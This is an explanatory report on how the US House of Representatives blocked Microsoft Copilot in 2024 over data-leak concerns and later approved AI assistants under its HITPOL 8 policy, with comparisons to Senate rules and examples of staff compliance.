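# The US House's 2024 block on Microsoft Copilot and its later adoption of AI assistants

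## How the House controls its staff's software, and its first chatbot rules

The US House of Representatives decides centrally which software its members and their staff may use for official work. In March 2024 it blocked Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that answers typed requests, called prompts, with text from a large language model. Catherine Szpindor, the officer responsible for the House's technology, told staff that her organisation would remove and block Copilot on all House Windows devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Copilot Use Banned in House Amid AI Data Concerns* (2024). Her cybersecurity office feared a leak of House data, meaning the drafts, emails and constituents' case files that offices hold for official work. In September 2025 the House announced a pilot of a better protected version of Copilot, and it has since approved several other assistants.

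The House blocked Copilot using controls it had created for online services in general, before the chatbots existed. It had already applied them to a chatbot once, in June 2023, when it let staff try ChatGPT under narrow conditions.

### Who decides

Szpindor was the Chief Administrative Officer (CAO), and the office she ran is also called the CAO. The House chooses a CAO at the start of each Congress to manage its finances, purchasing, technology and other services, including child care. The office is nonpartisan and takes no part in legislation. It has about 800 employees and contractors, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Vacant Position* notice. Szpindor joined the House in 2011 and was its acting chief information officer from 2015 to 2020, according to Roll Call's *Catherine Szpindor to step down as House CAO at end of year* (2025). Her deputy, Anne Binsted, has been acting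 CAO since she left.

The CAO's technology division, House Information Resources, includes the Office of Cybersecurity, which judges whether software is safe for House devices and data, and the House Digital Service, which builds tools for offices and ran the first chatbot trials. Kiko (2020) admitted in *Response to Modernizations Recommendations*, a letter he wrote as CAO, that offices saw the division as the organisation that tells them "No".

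Elected members have the final say on online services, through the Committee on House Administration. According to Kiko, the committee sets the standards, and the CAO checks products against them and makes recommendations, which the committee can overrule. He wrote that in practice, at least up to 2020, the committee had authorised only vendors that the CAO had found to meet the standards. The committee also has a modernization subcommittee, which presses for newer tools. Stephanie Bice chaired it in 2023, with Derek Kilmer as the senior member from the other party.

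The hundreds of member offices largely run themselves. Kiko put the typical office at 20 staff and counted more than 900 district offices around the country. Each Member has a separate budget, and the rules forbid Members to pool their money to develop technology. Many buy technical support from outside firms, and in 2020 only 66 Members relied on House Information Resources alone. In his testimony to the committee, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, deputy CAO Clocker (2024) said that each Member would have to prescribe how much staff may use AI, whatever the House-wide policy. The House can ban a tool in every office, but each Member decides whether their office uses a permitted one.

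### What the CAO can enforce

Technicians at the Office of the Chief Administrative Officer (CAO) remotely install and update software on House-managed devices. In the first half of 2026 they pushed new security certificates to more than 9,200 House-owned Windows machines, according to the CAO's *Semiannual Report* (2026). The Office of Cybersecurity also blocks applications it considers high risk, especially those that let someone control a computer remotely, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cybersecurity Policy Glossary* (2025). Phones that connect to the House network must have a PIN and meet minimum requirements for their settings.

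The House's ban on the messaging app WhatsApp shows how a software ban works in practice. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the CAO told staff they could not download or keep the mobile, desktop or browser version on any House device. The CAO also said it would contact anyone who had the app about removing it, which implies that it can see which applications are on a managed device. CyberScoop reported that the ban took effect on 30 June, a week after the notice.

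The House's rules on official business still apply when staff use personal phones, but the CAO has no comparable way to remove an application from those phones. Schuman, Wong and Vitka (2026), in *Testimony Before the House Appropriations Subcommittee on the Legislative Branch, FY 2027*, acknowledged that official work should stay on official systems, but said that staff may in practice use personal devices and accounts for messages, scheduling and documents, particularly when travelling. They asked Congress to fund voluntary security help for those devices and to give the CAO clear legal authority to offer it. If the CAO needs firmer authority even to hand out password managers, it is far from being able to police what staff type into a chatbot at home. A block on House computers can also push determined users to use chatbots on their own devices, though nobody has published figures on how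 often this happens.

### Approved cloud services

A chatbot falls under House rules mainly because it sends each prompt from the House network to the vendor's servers. That makes it a cloud service, meaning an outside online service that stores or processes House data. A 2016 House information security policy, HISPOL 17, governs House data held in the cloud or in other technology that the House does not run itself. Staff may use a cloud service for official business only if the Committee on House Administration has specifically authorised it under this policy. By January 2024 there were about 160 approved cloud services.

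A vendor cannot simply apply. An interested House office has to sponsor the product, which must be finished rather than in beta testing. The CAO's staff then run four reviews side by side, as set out in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Services* guidance:

- the vendor's maturity, finances and record with the federal government;
- the product's security controls and weaknesses;
- its effect on House systems, including how it maintains data;
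- the contract.

Some common grounds for refusal are ordinary security concerns, such as weak encryption or data stored abroad. The House also wants terms that protect its rights under the Speech or Debate Clause, the part of the Constitution that keeps courts and prosecutors from questioning members about their legislative work. It can refuse a company that will not change its standard terms to cover this, however good the company's security is. The current list also includes grounds specific to AI, such as a lack of evidence that the vendor tested the product and poor control of "model drift", the tendency of a model's performance to change over time.

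### Consumer, business and government versions

A review depends largely on which edition of an assistant an office wants, because vendors offer the same underlying model on very different terms. Editions differ in where the vendor processes prompts, who may keep them, and whether the vendor may train future models on them. A vendor that promises never to train on prompts may still keep copies of them.

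An individual who uses a consumer version accepts the vendor's standard terms. Prompts go to the vendor's general servers. The vendor may retain them, and may also use them for training unless the user opts out in the settings. The House Digital Service told staff to treat anything they shared with such tools as a public release. *Unleashing Efficiency*, from the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation, reproduces this guidance, which gives the example of a staffer pasting in a draft bill and the tool later giving parts of it to a stranger. A paid product can still be a consumer version. Infoxchange's *A quick look at the privacy policies for the most popular AI tools* lists ChatGPT Plus among OpenAI's consumer services, where users have to opt out of training.

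With a business version, the organisation holds the contract and manages the accounts. The vendor usually still processes prompts in its ordinary commercial cloud, but the contract normally rules out training on them and limits how long they are kept. Some business assistants can also search a user's work email and files, which makes them more useful but means a fault could expose far more than the text the user chose to paste.

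Consumer and business editions are both commercial versions. A government version runs in a separate cloud environment built to meet US government security requirements, with its own limits on where data is stored and who can access it. There is some dispute over whether this separation is worthwhile. Lawyers writing on LexBlog thought some agencies would probably see government-only clouds as more secure, but read 2024 White House guidance as an effort to largely replace them with infrastructure shared with private customers.

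### FedRAMP, and whether it binds Congress

The usual standard for those government requirements is FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which the General Services Administration runs. A cloud service goes through a standard security assessment, and other agencies can then reuse the result. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, from the White House Office of Management and Budget, gives the purpose as avoiding duplicated effort.

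FedRAMP does not bind the House. The U.S. Code places the programme's duties on "the head of each agency", and the FedRAMP statute takes its definition of "agency" from an older section of federal law, which limits the term to the executive branch and independent regulators. Even executive agencies decide for themselves whether a given use of an online service falls within the programme's scope.

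The House still uses FedRAMP authorisation as evidence of a product's security. Kiko wrote that his staff had to rely partly on outside sources of this kind for cloud products, because they could not inspect a vendor's systems as they would their own. Many smaller vendors had no FedRAMP authorisation, so the House had to attempt the checks itself, which took considerable time. The House can therefore approve a product that lacks the authorisation, though the process is slow, and can reject an authorised product over its contract terms.

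### The ChatGPT rule of June 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the CAO first responded by letting some staff try it. On 6 April 2023, the CAO announced a working group and gave out 40 licences for ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, according to the Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024). Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported that the House-wide rule followed in a notice dated 23 June, which reached staff on 26 June.

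In *Only ChatGPT Plus Chat Bot Authorized for Use with Non-Sensitive Data*, Szpindor (2023) told offices that the committee had provisionally authorised ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, on three conditions. Offices could use it for "research and evaluation only" and could not build it into their regular workflow. They could enter only nonsensitive data and could not, for example, enter blocks of text that were not already public. They also had to switch on the privacy settings, which were off by default, to stop ChatGPT from saving their history or feeding their conversations back into the model. She did not authorise any other version of ChatGPT or any other large language model.

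The second condition limited the tool's value most. Constituent letters, draft speeches and unreleased bills are not public, so the rule excluded much of the text on which a congressional office would want help. Under the third condition, staff who turned on the privacy settings lost features such as plug-ins that could read PDFs and, later, the option to build custom versions of ChatGPT, the Brennan Center noted. That condition also depended on every user remembering to change a setting. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat active in AI policy, objected to the whole approach and argued that staff should be free to use AI tools for any purpose they see fit, according to FedScoop's *Congressional AI proponent Ted Lieu pushes back on ChatGPT restrictions*. His position is hard to reconcile with the draft-bill example, at least for a consumer product, because one careless paste could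 put another office's confidential text at risk.

Clocker testified that the CAO had done legal and security reviews of ChatGPT, Google's Bard, and Microsoft's Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot. The committee could approve ChatGPT Plus, the only one it allowed, because of these reviews and because the House had secured changes to ChatGPT's legal terms. Clocker said in January 2024 that the other two did not meet House requirements. He gave no product-by-product reasons, so it is unclear how much security and contract language each contributed to Bing Chat's failure.

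The Senate, which runs its own technology, decided differently in December 2023. It rated all three chatbots a moderate risk if users followed its controls, and allowed staff to use each for research with nonsensitive data. In its notice *Conversational AI Services Available for Research and Evaluation*, the Senate Sergeant at Arms told staff to assume that others might see whatever they entered. Both chambers saw the danger of entering sensitive text, but the Senate was more willing to trust its staff to avoid it.

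### The position at the end of 2023

From September to December 2023, the Committee on House Administration and its modernization subcommittee published four short monthly updates on AI in the legislative branch, the *Flash Report* (2023) series. They show that the House was using AI more widely than the June rule suggests.

By December the CAO's advisory group had more than 200 staff from over 120 offices. A month later, Clocker put the number of offices at about 150. Members got free ChatGPT Plus licences in return for reporting regularly on what worked and what didn't. According to the two foundations' guide, scans of House network traffic suggested that up to a quarter of staff were regularly using some form of generative AI. In a workforce of roughly 10,000, that could mean up to 2,500 people, most of them outside the advisory group.

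The December report also had a table of current uses. Some were established software, such as helpdesk chatbots and a tool for comparing bills with existing law. Others sat awkwardly with "research and evaluation only":

| Area of work | Uses the committee listed |
|---|---|
| Constituent services | Generating correspondence; help with casework, such as checking that a person lives in the district |
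| Communication | Drafting emails, memos and briefings; first drafts of talking points |
| Legislation | Summarising long documents; correcting, refining and summarising draft bills |
| Front office | Scheduling for Members |

The table does not show which product staff used for each task, so it does not prove that anyone broke the rule. But one participant in the advisory group reported replying faster to "all of our correspondence with constituents", which sounds like regular workflow. The CAO was already discussing whether to lift the research-only restriction, perhaps as soon as 2024.

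The committee was worried about software that the House had already approved. In November it told the CAO to prioritize reviewing the vendors approved under HISPOL 17 over longer-term exploration of other AI tools and possible pilots. An approval covers a product as it was when the CAO examined it, and during 2023 vendors were adding AI features to products that offices used every day. Clocker accepted that the roughly 160 approved services would need another security review if they gained such features. Every House office had moved to Microsoft's Office 365 suite by 2020, and Microsoft was now building Copilot into it. Clocker promised a full legal and security evaluation of the version with Copilot before the CAO recommended it.

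The CAO remained open to pilots and to Microsoft's products. In December the committee reported that the CAO was exploring secure language models under the House's own control, and named Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets an organisation run OpenAI's models inside its own cloud account. The CAO saw the service as a possible technical baseline for larger projects that the committee had not yet approved.

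## The March 2024 block on Copilot

Three months later, the CAO blocked the version of Copilot then on the market. On Friday 29 March 2024, Axios published parts of an emailed notice in which Szpindor told offices that Copilot was "unauthorized for House use". She wrote that the Office of Cybersecurity considered it a risk because of "the threat of leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services", and that her staff would remove it from all House Windows devices and block it there. Bloomberg Government confirmed the email that day and reported that the removal applied immediately.

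Even before the March 2024 block, House staff did not have permission to use Copilot for official work, because the June 2023 rule allowed only ChatGPT Plus. In March the CAO stopped relying on staff to follow that rule and removed Copilot from their computers.

### What the block covered

The CAO's office told Axios that the notice applied to the commercial version. That left some room for confusion, because Microsoft used the name Copilot for several products:

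- the free web chatbot, formerly Bing Chat;
- the same chatbot with "commercial data protection", for people signed in with eligible work accounts;
- Copilot for Microsoft 365, now Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could also draw on a user's work email and files;
- Copilot in Windows, a desktop pane that passed requests to one of the other three.

MSSP Alert, a trade site for security contractors, thought the banned product was the paid Microsoft 365 assistant. But Szpindor named only "the Microsoft Copilot application", and her office contrasted the commercial version with a future government one, which suggests that it meant all four.

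Many headlines wrongly described the House ban as a ban by Congress. Axios used "Congress" in its headline, and other outlets repeated the error, including Reuters in *US Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot, Axios reports*, although the text of both stories correctly named the House. Szpindor had no authority over the Senate, whose December guidance still let staff use the same Microsoft chatbot under conditions. FedScoop reported that the Senate loosened those conditions when it approved Copilot for wider use in 2026.

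Neither Axios nor Bloomberg Government reported an actual leak. The Office of Cybersecurity wrote of a threat, so the public evidence suggests the block was precautionary. The passages Axios quoted do not explain how a leak could happen, but Microsoft's documents from the period make it possible to work out one way.

### One letter, step by step

Suppose a constituent writes to their representative about a delayed disability claim, giving a name, address, diagnosis and claim number. A caseworker uses the consumer chatbot, through Copilot in Windows, to summarize the message.

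1. The caseworker copies the letter from an email. If the Copilot pane is open, it may offer to send the copied text to the chat, according to Microsoft's *Copilot in Windows (Preview) Supplemental Terms*. At this point the letter is still on a House computer and under House control.

2. The caseworker accepts and presses Enter, and the letter goes to Microsoft's consumer service. A work account is no protection in itself: Microsoft explained on its support page that Copilot in Windows used the consumer chatbot if the organisation was not using one of the business options. The House now loses control of storage, because the letter is on servers that it has not approved. This is the leak that the Office of Cybersecurity described, and it requires no hacker and no malfunction.

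3. Copilot saves the exchange in the caseworker's chat history. The caseworker can delete it there, but in the privacy statement then in force Microsoft (2024) warned that clearing the history did not delete information from its search logs. The consumer terms treat the user as the customer, so the House has no obvious way to find the copy or have it erased.

4. Microsoft now decides who may see the letter. It stated that its processing of personal data could include manual review by employees or vendors, and that it disclosed data in response to some requests from law enforcement and other government agencies. A request of that kind might never reach the House's lawyers. If the caseworker had pasted in a draft bill, the House might have lost its first chance to object under the Speech or Debate Clause.

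5. The House also loses control of later use. Under Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, users let Microsoft, its affiliates and "third party partners" use their prompts in running Microsoft's businesses, with rights to copy, distribute and publicly display them. Online services often claim rights this broad, and the wording is no evidence that Microsoft ever published anyone's prompt. But users also had to warrant that they owned or controlled the rights in what they entered, which a caseworker can hardly promise about a stranger's letter.

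All of these losses could happen even if nobody trained a model on the letter. Training is a separate risk, and in March 2024 it was probably still a future one for this product. That August, Microsoft announced in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024) that it would "soon start" using consumer Copilot data to train the generative models behind Copilot. It promised an opt-out and said it would first remove names, addresses and other identifying details. Opting out would not have reduced the risk that the House named, because the letter would still have been on Microsoft's servers.

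### What the business versions changed

Microsoft offered organisations much better terms than it offered consumers, though its two business products differed from each other almost as much as from the consumer one. The table lists the terms Microsoft published between March and August 2024.

| | Consumer Copilot | Copilot with commercial data protection | Copilot for Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
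| Where a prompt goes | Microsoft's consumer service | Outside the organisation's own Microsoft 365 environment | Stays within the Microsoft 365 service |
| What Microsoft keeps | Chat history and search logs | Nothing after the session ends | Prompts and responses, under the organisation's contract |
| Who can manage the record | The user | Nobody, since Microsoft discards it | The user and the organisation's administrators |
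| Training of the underlying models | Planned from late 2024, with an opt-out | No | No |
| Work files it can draw on | Only what the user supplies | Only what the user supplies | Anything the user has permission to view |

The protected web chatbot would have dealt with most of steps 3 to 5, but not step 2. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* told customers that prompts left their Microsoft 365 environment, that Microsoft was the data controller (the party that decides how to use the data), and that its usual Data Protection Addendum did not apply. Microsoft offered organisations no usage reports or audits. The agreement was also with the wrong party from the House's point of view, because Microsoft (2023) defined "you" as the individual user, not the organisation.

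Copilot for Microsoft 365 came much closer to what the House wanted. Microsoft ran it on its own Azure OpenAI service rather than OpenAI's public one, and had opted out of having people review content for abuse. Administrators could search the stored prompts and set how long to keep them. Under its enterprise contracts, Microsoft classed prompts and answers as Customer Data, so its existing commitments covered them.

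### The same letter in a government version

Microsoft had not yet released a government version of the assistant, but it had described safeguards for a related product. In its guidance of 26 March 2024 on Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom assistants, Microsoft promised to keep government customers' content physically separate from other customers' content, store it in the United States and allow only screened Microsoft staff to access it, according to TechRadar's *US Congress bans staff from using Microsoft Copilot*. We assume that a government Copilot combined these safeguards with the terms of the Microsoft 365 product.

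When a caseworker using a government version of Copilot opens a letter in Outlook or Word and asks for a summary, the text goes to a separate government cloud under a contract with the House. House administrators can find the exchange later and delete it on a schedule. Microsoft gets no general licence to use the letter and does not train on it. If the House has approved the service, this is not a leak in the sense the Office of Cybersecurity meant. But the House decides on approval separately, and until it completes its own review, even a government version is a "non-House approved" cloud service.

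Several risks remain, and one is greater than with the consumer chatbot, which had access only to what the user gave it. The assistant can retrieve any file that the caseworker has permission to open, so if a colleague has shared a folder too widely, a question about one constituent could bring up another's medical details. Microsoft therefore told customers to set their permissions correctly. It also explained that the assistant could send search terms drawn from a prompt to Bing if the web plugin was on, and that outside plugins handled data under their own terms. A government version might restrict these features, but the House would have to check. Wherever the data is stored, the summary could still be wrong, for example by leaving out a deadline for an appeal.

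### Microsoft's reply and the promised review

Microsoft did not contest the decision in its statement to Axios. A spokesperson acknowledged that government users had "higher security requirements for data" and pointed to a roadmap of tools, including Copilot, that would meet federal security and compliance requirements. The company intended to deliver them later in 2024, and Axios expected them that summer. The day before that statement, Microsoft had published a post assuring commercial and public-sector customers that its existing privacy commitments also covered its enterprise AI products, though not its consumer chatbot.

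On Wednesday 3 April, five days after the block, Szpindor told staff that the CAO planned to review the government version, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers* (2024). She did not guarantee that the review would lead to access. Still, the second notice made clear that the House objected to the conditions under which Microsoft handled the data and had not ruled out Copilot itself.

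### Whether the House should have blocked it

The House could have allowed Copilot for research with nonsensitive data, as it did with ChatGPT Plus. The Senate Sergeant at Arms did this with the same Microsoft chatbot, telling staff to treat it like a public website and warning that a series of prompts could reveal more than any single one. This approach lets staff learn what the tools can do, but it depends on every user making the right choice every time.

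That weakness matters more for Copilot than for ChatGPT Plus. An office had to decide to buy ChatGPT Plus, after the House had secured changes to its legal terms, whereas Copilot came with the operating system. Microsoft turned Copilot on by default in version 23H2 of Windows 11, according to Dell's *Microsoft Copilot in Windows*, although it had previously left it off on some centrally managed machines. Microsoft's *Policy CSP*, a reference page for administrators, confirms that users could open Copilot wherever it was available unless an administrator had disabled it. A caseworker could therefore start using Copilot without deciding to adopt a new tool, prompted by its offer to take text they had just copied.

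Microsoft could also change the software on a customer's machine without being asked. An update to its Edge browser, released on 28 March, mistakenly added a Copilot component to some Windows computers, according to heise online's *Microsoft: Edge update can unintentionally install Copilot app*. Microsoft said the component did nothing, and there is no sign that it prompted the House's notice a day later. But the incident shows why a security office might prefer a firm block to a list of conditions.

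This argument is stronger for the Windows pane than for the website. Administrators could have switched off the pane with a single policy setting and left the website available on the Senate's terms. That compromise would have removed the constant temptation to paste text into the pane, but it would still have relied on staff to keep sensitive text out of the chatbot.

Another option was to permit a business version. Microsoft's *Manage Copilot* describes three ways for administrators to stop eligible staff from using the chatbot without commercial data protection on the organisation's network. The House may not have been eligible. Redmond Channel Partner (2023) reported in December 2023 that Microsoft did not offer this protection to government cloud customers, and Directions on Microsoft (2024) found the same the following August. Coverage of the block does not specify which Microsoft cloud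 held the House's accounts. Even with this protection, prompts would still have gone to a service that the House had not approved, which was the stated reason for the block.

The House's position is hardest to defend for Copilot for Microsoft 365. MSSP Alert asked whether Congress was overreacting and cited the security firm Quorum Cyber's confidence in the product's protections. As described, those protections met most of the concerns in the caseworker example. But Microsoft reserved the right to process queries from customers outside the European Union in the US, the EU or other regions, and the House can refuse a service for storing data abroad. The House would also have had to check file permissions across hundreds of separately run offices. These are good reasons to finish a review before approving the product, but they are weaker evidence that it was unsafe, and the CAO published no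 evidence that it was.

The main practical objection to the block is that it could push staff to use their personal accounts. Engadget's *Microsoft Copilot has reportedly been blocked on all Congress-owned devices* pointed out that nothing stopped them from using Copilot on their own phones and laptops. Microsoft also warned administrators that its network controls did not work away from the organisation's network. If a caseworker sent the letter to a personal phone, the block would make things worse, because the same consumer terms would apply and the House would lose the device and network logs that might have revealed it. The House's earlier network scans indicate that staff were tempted, and a caseworker with a backlog of letters had no authorised chatbot for the job.

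However, moving a letter to a personal device takes more effort than clicking on a suggestion in Windows, which takes almost none, and most staff would know they were breaking a rule. The block probably prevented more careless pasting than it caused deliberate evasion, but this is a guess without usage figures from before and after. The objection is a better argument for quickly giving staff an approved assistant than for leaving the consumer one on their computers.

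## The 2024 AI policy and the review of each tool

The Copilot block was the second time in nine months that the CAO had sent staff a notice about a single chatbot. The Committee on House Administration had asked the CAO for a broader AI policy in August 2023. A year later the committee approved House Information Technology Policy 8, or HITPOL 8, which sets rules for AI tools in general. The House has not published the text. Outsiders know it through the committee's reports, a review by POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit led by former congressional staffers, and internal documents that The Washington Post obtained in 2026.

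### From a private meeting to a standing policy

On 19 March 2024, ten days before the Copilot block, the committee held a private roundtable on how much authority the House might delegate to AI. The outside experts came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Defense Department and two nonprofits. The CAO, the House's general counsel and its parliamentarian also took part. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post report from August 2026, reports that about 150 chiefs of staff attended a 2024 meeting, almost certainly this one.

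After the roundtable, the Committee on House Administration published five guardrails for any AI tool in the House:

- People make the final decisions, especially those with significant impact.
- Offices have clear policies on privacy, security and ethics, and the House keeps an inventory of the AI it uses.
- Staff test tools before deployment and keep monitoring them afterwards.
- Offices are open about their use of AI, and consider disclosing when it has helped to draft legislation.
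- Members and staff receive training.

The committee kept the guardrails general so that offices could adapt them. The guardrails did not specify which products staff could use or what information staff could type into them. When the guardrails appeared, ChatGPT Plus was still the only tool the CAO had approved, according to FedScoop's *Congressional panel outlines five guardrails for AI use in House*.

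The committee first applied the guardrails to purchasing. Between April and June 2024, it added them to its technology approval forms because vendors kept adding AI features to approved software. It also began contacting vendors of transcription and casework software about their plans. A check at purchase or renewal might catch a new feature in an office's existing casework system, which a ban on one named chatbot would not cover.

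Meanwhile, the CAO was drafting the policy. It gave the Committee on House Administration a preliminary version in March, met NIST in May, consulted other House offices and the Senate, and submitted the text in late June. The committee approved it in late August, according to Nextgov's *House of Representatives adopts baseline policy for AI use* (2024). The committee and the CAO announced the policy on 19 September, in the committee's *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024).

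The committee had urged the CAO to start training staff immediately, but the CAO held off on widespread AI training until it had an approved policy. In February, it had stopped paying for ChatGPT Plus licences. Offices could buy their own and no longer had to report to the CAO on how they used them. The CAO hoped this would encourage use, but it also lost one of its few direct sources of information about what staff did with the tool.

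In January 2025 the House referred to HITPOL 8 in the rules package for the new Congress. POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules* quotes the clause, which called for work on AI to incorporate "specific AI principles from HITPOL 8" to guide Members and institutional offices "if they choose" to use the technology. That gave the policy the backing of the whole chamber. The committee planned to review the policy at least once a year, so it can change more often than the rules.

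### What staff may do, and with which tools

The three accounts of the policy overlap but differ in what they cover. The committee's final report for 2024 describes the policy's purpose and gives a few examples. POPVOX Foundation's review, as summarized in *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, has more on everyday work. The Post's report is the latest and covers House guidance as it stood in the summer of 2026.

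| Use of AI | Reported rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Internal work with no sensitive information and no major decision | Generally allowed | The Spokesman-Review |
| Constituent correspondence; talking points for a Member | Allowed if a manager approves | The Spokesman-Review |
| Support for assistive technology | Eligible for fast approval | Committee on House Administration |
| Entering constituents' personal information | Barred | The Spokesman-Review, The Philadelphia Inquirer |
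| Deepfakes | Barred | All three |
| Personnel decisions | Barred | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Finalizing legislation | Barred | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

The committee's version of the deepfake rule is narrower than the other two. It describes a ban on generating deepfake images and using them without the owner's permission, which might allow an artificial version of a Member's face if the Member consents.

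These rules permit much more than the "research and evaluation" allowed in 2023. With a manager's approval, a caseworker can now ask a chatbot to draft a reply about a delayed disability claim. But the caseworker cannot paste in the constituent's letter, because it contains personal information. They would have to describe the problem in general terms and add the details to the draft themselves, which protects the constituent but takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

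By April 2026 the CAO had "conditionally approved" Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini, ChatGPT Pro and Anthropic's Claude Pro, among other tools, according to a POPVOX Foundation review reported in Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026). The Gemini approval applies to use through Google Workspace, Google's office software, according to POPVOX's scan of House spending. The foundation's newsletter, Keeping Pace, reported in 2026 that neither chamber had formally approved AI agents, which carry out multistep tasks on a user's behalf.

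The House has not published its conditions for each product. Those conditions matter because ChatGPT Pro and Claude Pro are subscriptions sold to individuals. Unless the House secured changes to the legal terms of these subscriptions, as it had for ChatGPT Plus, the ban on sensitive data is the main protection.

### How the CAO reviews a tool

Any House employee can propose a tool or a new use for one through an online form. As the Committee on House Administration described the process in 2024, the CAO's staff record the request, carry out a cybersecurity review and discuss the case with senior staff in the AI Center. They then send a recommendation to the committee. A product that holds House data in the cloud also needs approval under HISPOL 17, the older cloud policy.

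The Office of the Chief Administrative Officer (CAO) reported that from January to June 2026, its vendor managers processed 26 new cloud product requests for final approval and the House AI Center supported recommendations for 15 AI services, with more reviews under way. CAO staff rated 90 percent of the approved cloud and AI products as moderate risk and 1 percent as high risk.

The CAO did not disclose how many of the 26 requests succeeded, how many involved AI, or whether all 15 recommendations were favourable. The percentages cannot describe the 26 requests alone, since one product would be about 4 percent of them. For a single high-risk product to round to 1 percent, the total would have to be at least 67, so the CAO was probably also counting approvals from earlier periods. The ratings show that the CAO will accept some risk and, in rare cases, high risk. However, they cover only approved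 products, and the report does not give waiting times.

Aubrey Wilson, a former deputy staff director of the committee who now works at POPVOX Foundation, complained mainly about waiting times. In her March 2026 *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, she told House appropriators that reviews lasting more than a year were "not uncommon" and that some applicants never received a formal response. She blamed a process that put every submission through the same assessment, regardless of risk. She also said that the AI Center had operated without dedicated staff or funding.

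Wilson knows the process well, but she gave no count of delayed cases. Her organisation also trains congressional staff in AI, and in the same testimony she asked for $1 million for a new House office to do that kind of work. But the CAO's figures do not contradict her, because an office can process 26 requests in six months while other requests wait for a year. Such a delay is a particular problem for AI products because vendors change them every few months, so the CAO may finish reviewing a version that the vendor has already replaced.

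Wilson's account seems to conflict with that of the Committee on House Administration, which reported in December 2024 that HITPOL 8 had created a "risk-based framework" and let the House fast-track some uses. Both could be right, because the committee was writing about uses of AI, while Wilson was writing about the technical assessment of products. For example, the House could quickly agree that AI should help a staff member with a disability, and then take a year to clear the software.

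Wilson asked for $500,000 to hire more reviewers and to match the depth of each review to the risk. Minor updates to authorised platforms would get a faster review, as would tools with a good security record in similar government settings. Tools that need sensitive Member or constituent data would still get a full review. Based on the CAO's ratings, low-risk products appear to make up only about 9 percent of approvals, so a faster review limited to them would probably save little time. Most of the time saved would have to come from updates and from relying on other institutions' checks, as the House already does in part when it accepts FedRAMP authorisation as evidence. The House would also need to define "minor" carefully, because a vendor could describe a new assistant with access to an office's files as an update.

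The CAO's refusals in 2025 suggest how it judges tools. In January, Axios reported that the CAO had told offices not to use DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, while it was under review. The CAO had restricted the service on House devices and warned that attackers were already using it to deliver malicious software. When the CAO banned WhatsApp in June, the Office of Cybersecurity cited a lack of transparency about how the app protected user data and the absence of encryption for stored data. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, objected strongly, arguing that the app's end-to-end encryption made it more secure than most of the apps the CAO had approved.

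In both cases, as with Copilot, the CAO's reported reasons concerned the security of data and devices. With WhatsApp, the CAO treated the vendor's failure to explain its protections as a risk in itself. These security criteria are a reasonable way to decide which products may hold House data, but they don't assess whether a chatbot's answers are accurate or politically slanted, which the committee's guardrail on testing was also supposed to cover.

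### The Senate's two tiers

In October 2025 the Senate adopted a framework that sorts approved AI tools into two tiers by the kind of data they may receive, as Wilson explained in FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. Tier 1 tools may receive only nonsensitive Senate data, while Tier 2 tools may receive official Senate data. In March 2026 the Senate gave its first Tier 2 approvals to Microsoft's Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. It offered each employee a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT.

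This makes it clearer to Senate staff whether they can put a particular document into a particular tool, which is the question they face most often. The Senate still advises them not to enter personally identifiable information or details of physical security. It is also no more open about its rules than the House. FedScoop noted that the Senate's AI policy and framework are both internal, and Wilson pointed out that neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools or the requirements for approval.

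The two lists also differ on Claude, which the House allows and the Senate does not, as Wilson explained in an interview by Tews (2026), *Can Congress Use AI?*. An aide who changes chambers, or works on a bill with a colleague in the other one, could easily get the rules wrong.

### Whether staff follow the rules

In the summer of 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that began with a garbled phrase, a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". An aide had copied a chatbot's answer into the public record without removing the surrounding text. Luna was unconcerned and said "most staff use it". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the aide had not broken House rules.

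That conclusion is probably right. Claude is among the approved tools, a summary is not legislation, and nothing in it appears to have been sensitive. But the summary was for publication, so it fell outside the general permission for internal work. It looks more like the talking points and constituent letters that need a manager's approval. It is not publicly known whether anyone in the office approved it beforehand, and Luna's support for the aide came afterwards.

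The aide would have broken the rules by using Claude to settle the amendment's final wording or by pasting in a constituent's account of why the amendment was needed. Using a different chatbot might also have broken them. Luna said that she preferred Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, but Grok does not appear in any published account of the House's approved tools, though those accounts may be incomplete. POPVOX found one $300 payment for xAI or Grok in House spending records from January 2025 to March 2026, but the payment does not show what the office used it for.

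The stray time stamp was embarrassing but harmless. The same line also described something as identical to a bill from an earlier Congress, and staff told the Post that chatbots occasionally invent bills. If nobody noticed the words "Claude responded", probably nobody checked the comparison either. The aide could therefore follow every specific rule and still fall short of the committee's first guardrail, which relies on a person to review the AI's output.

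Other cases in the Post's report look more serious. A Republican aide exported years of text messages and all his phone contacts to a personal Claude account, then had Claude build a database of his dealings with reporters. If those messages included unpublished plans or constituents' details, he may have moved House data to an account the House does not control. He knew he should keep constituent data out of AI, but said of the other rules, "I don't know all of them."

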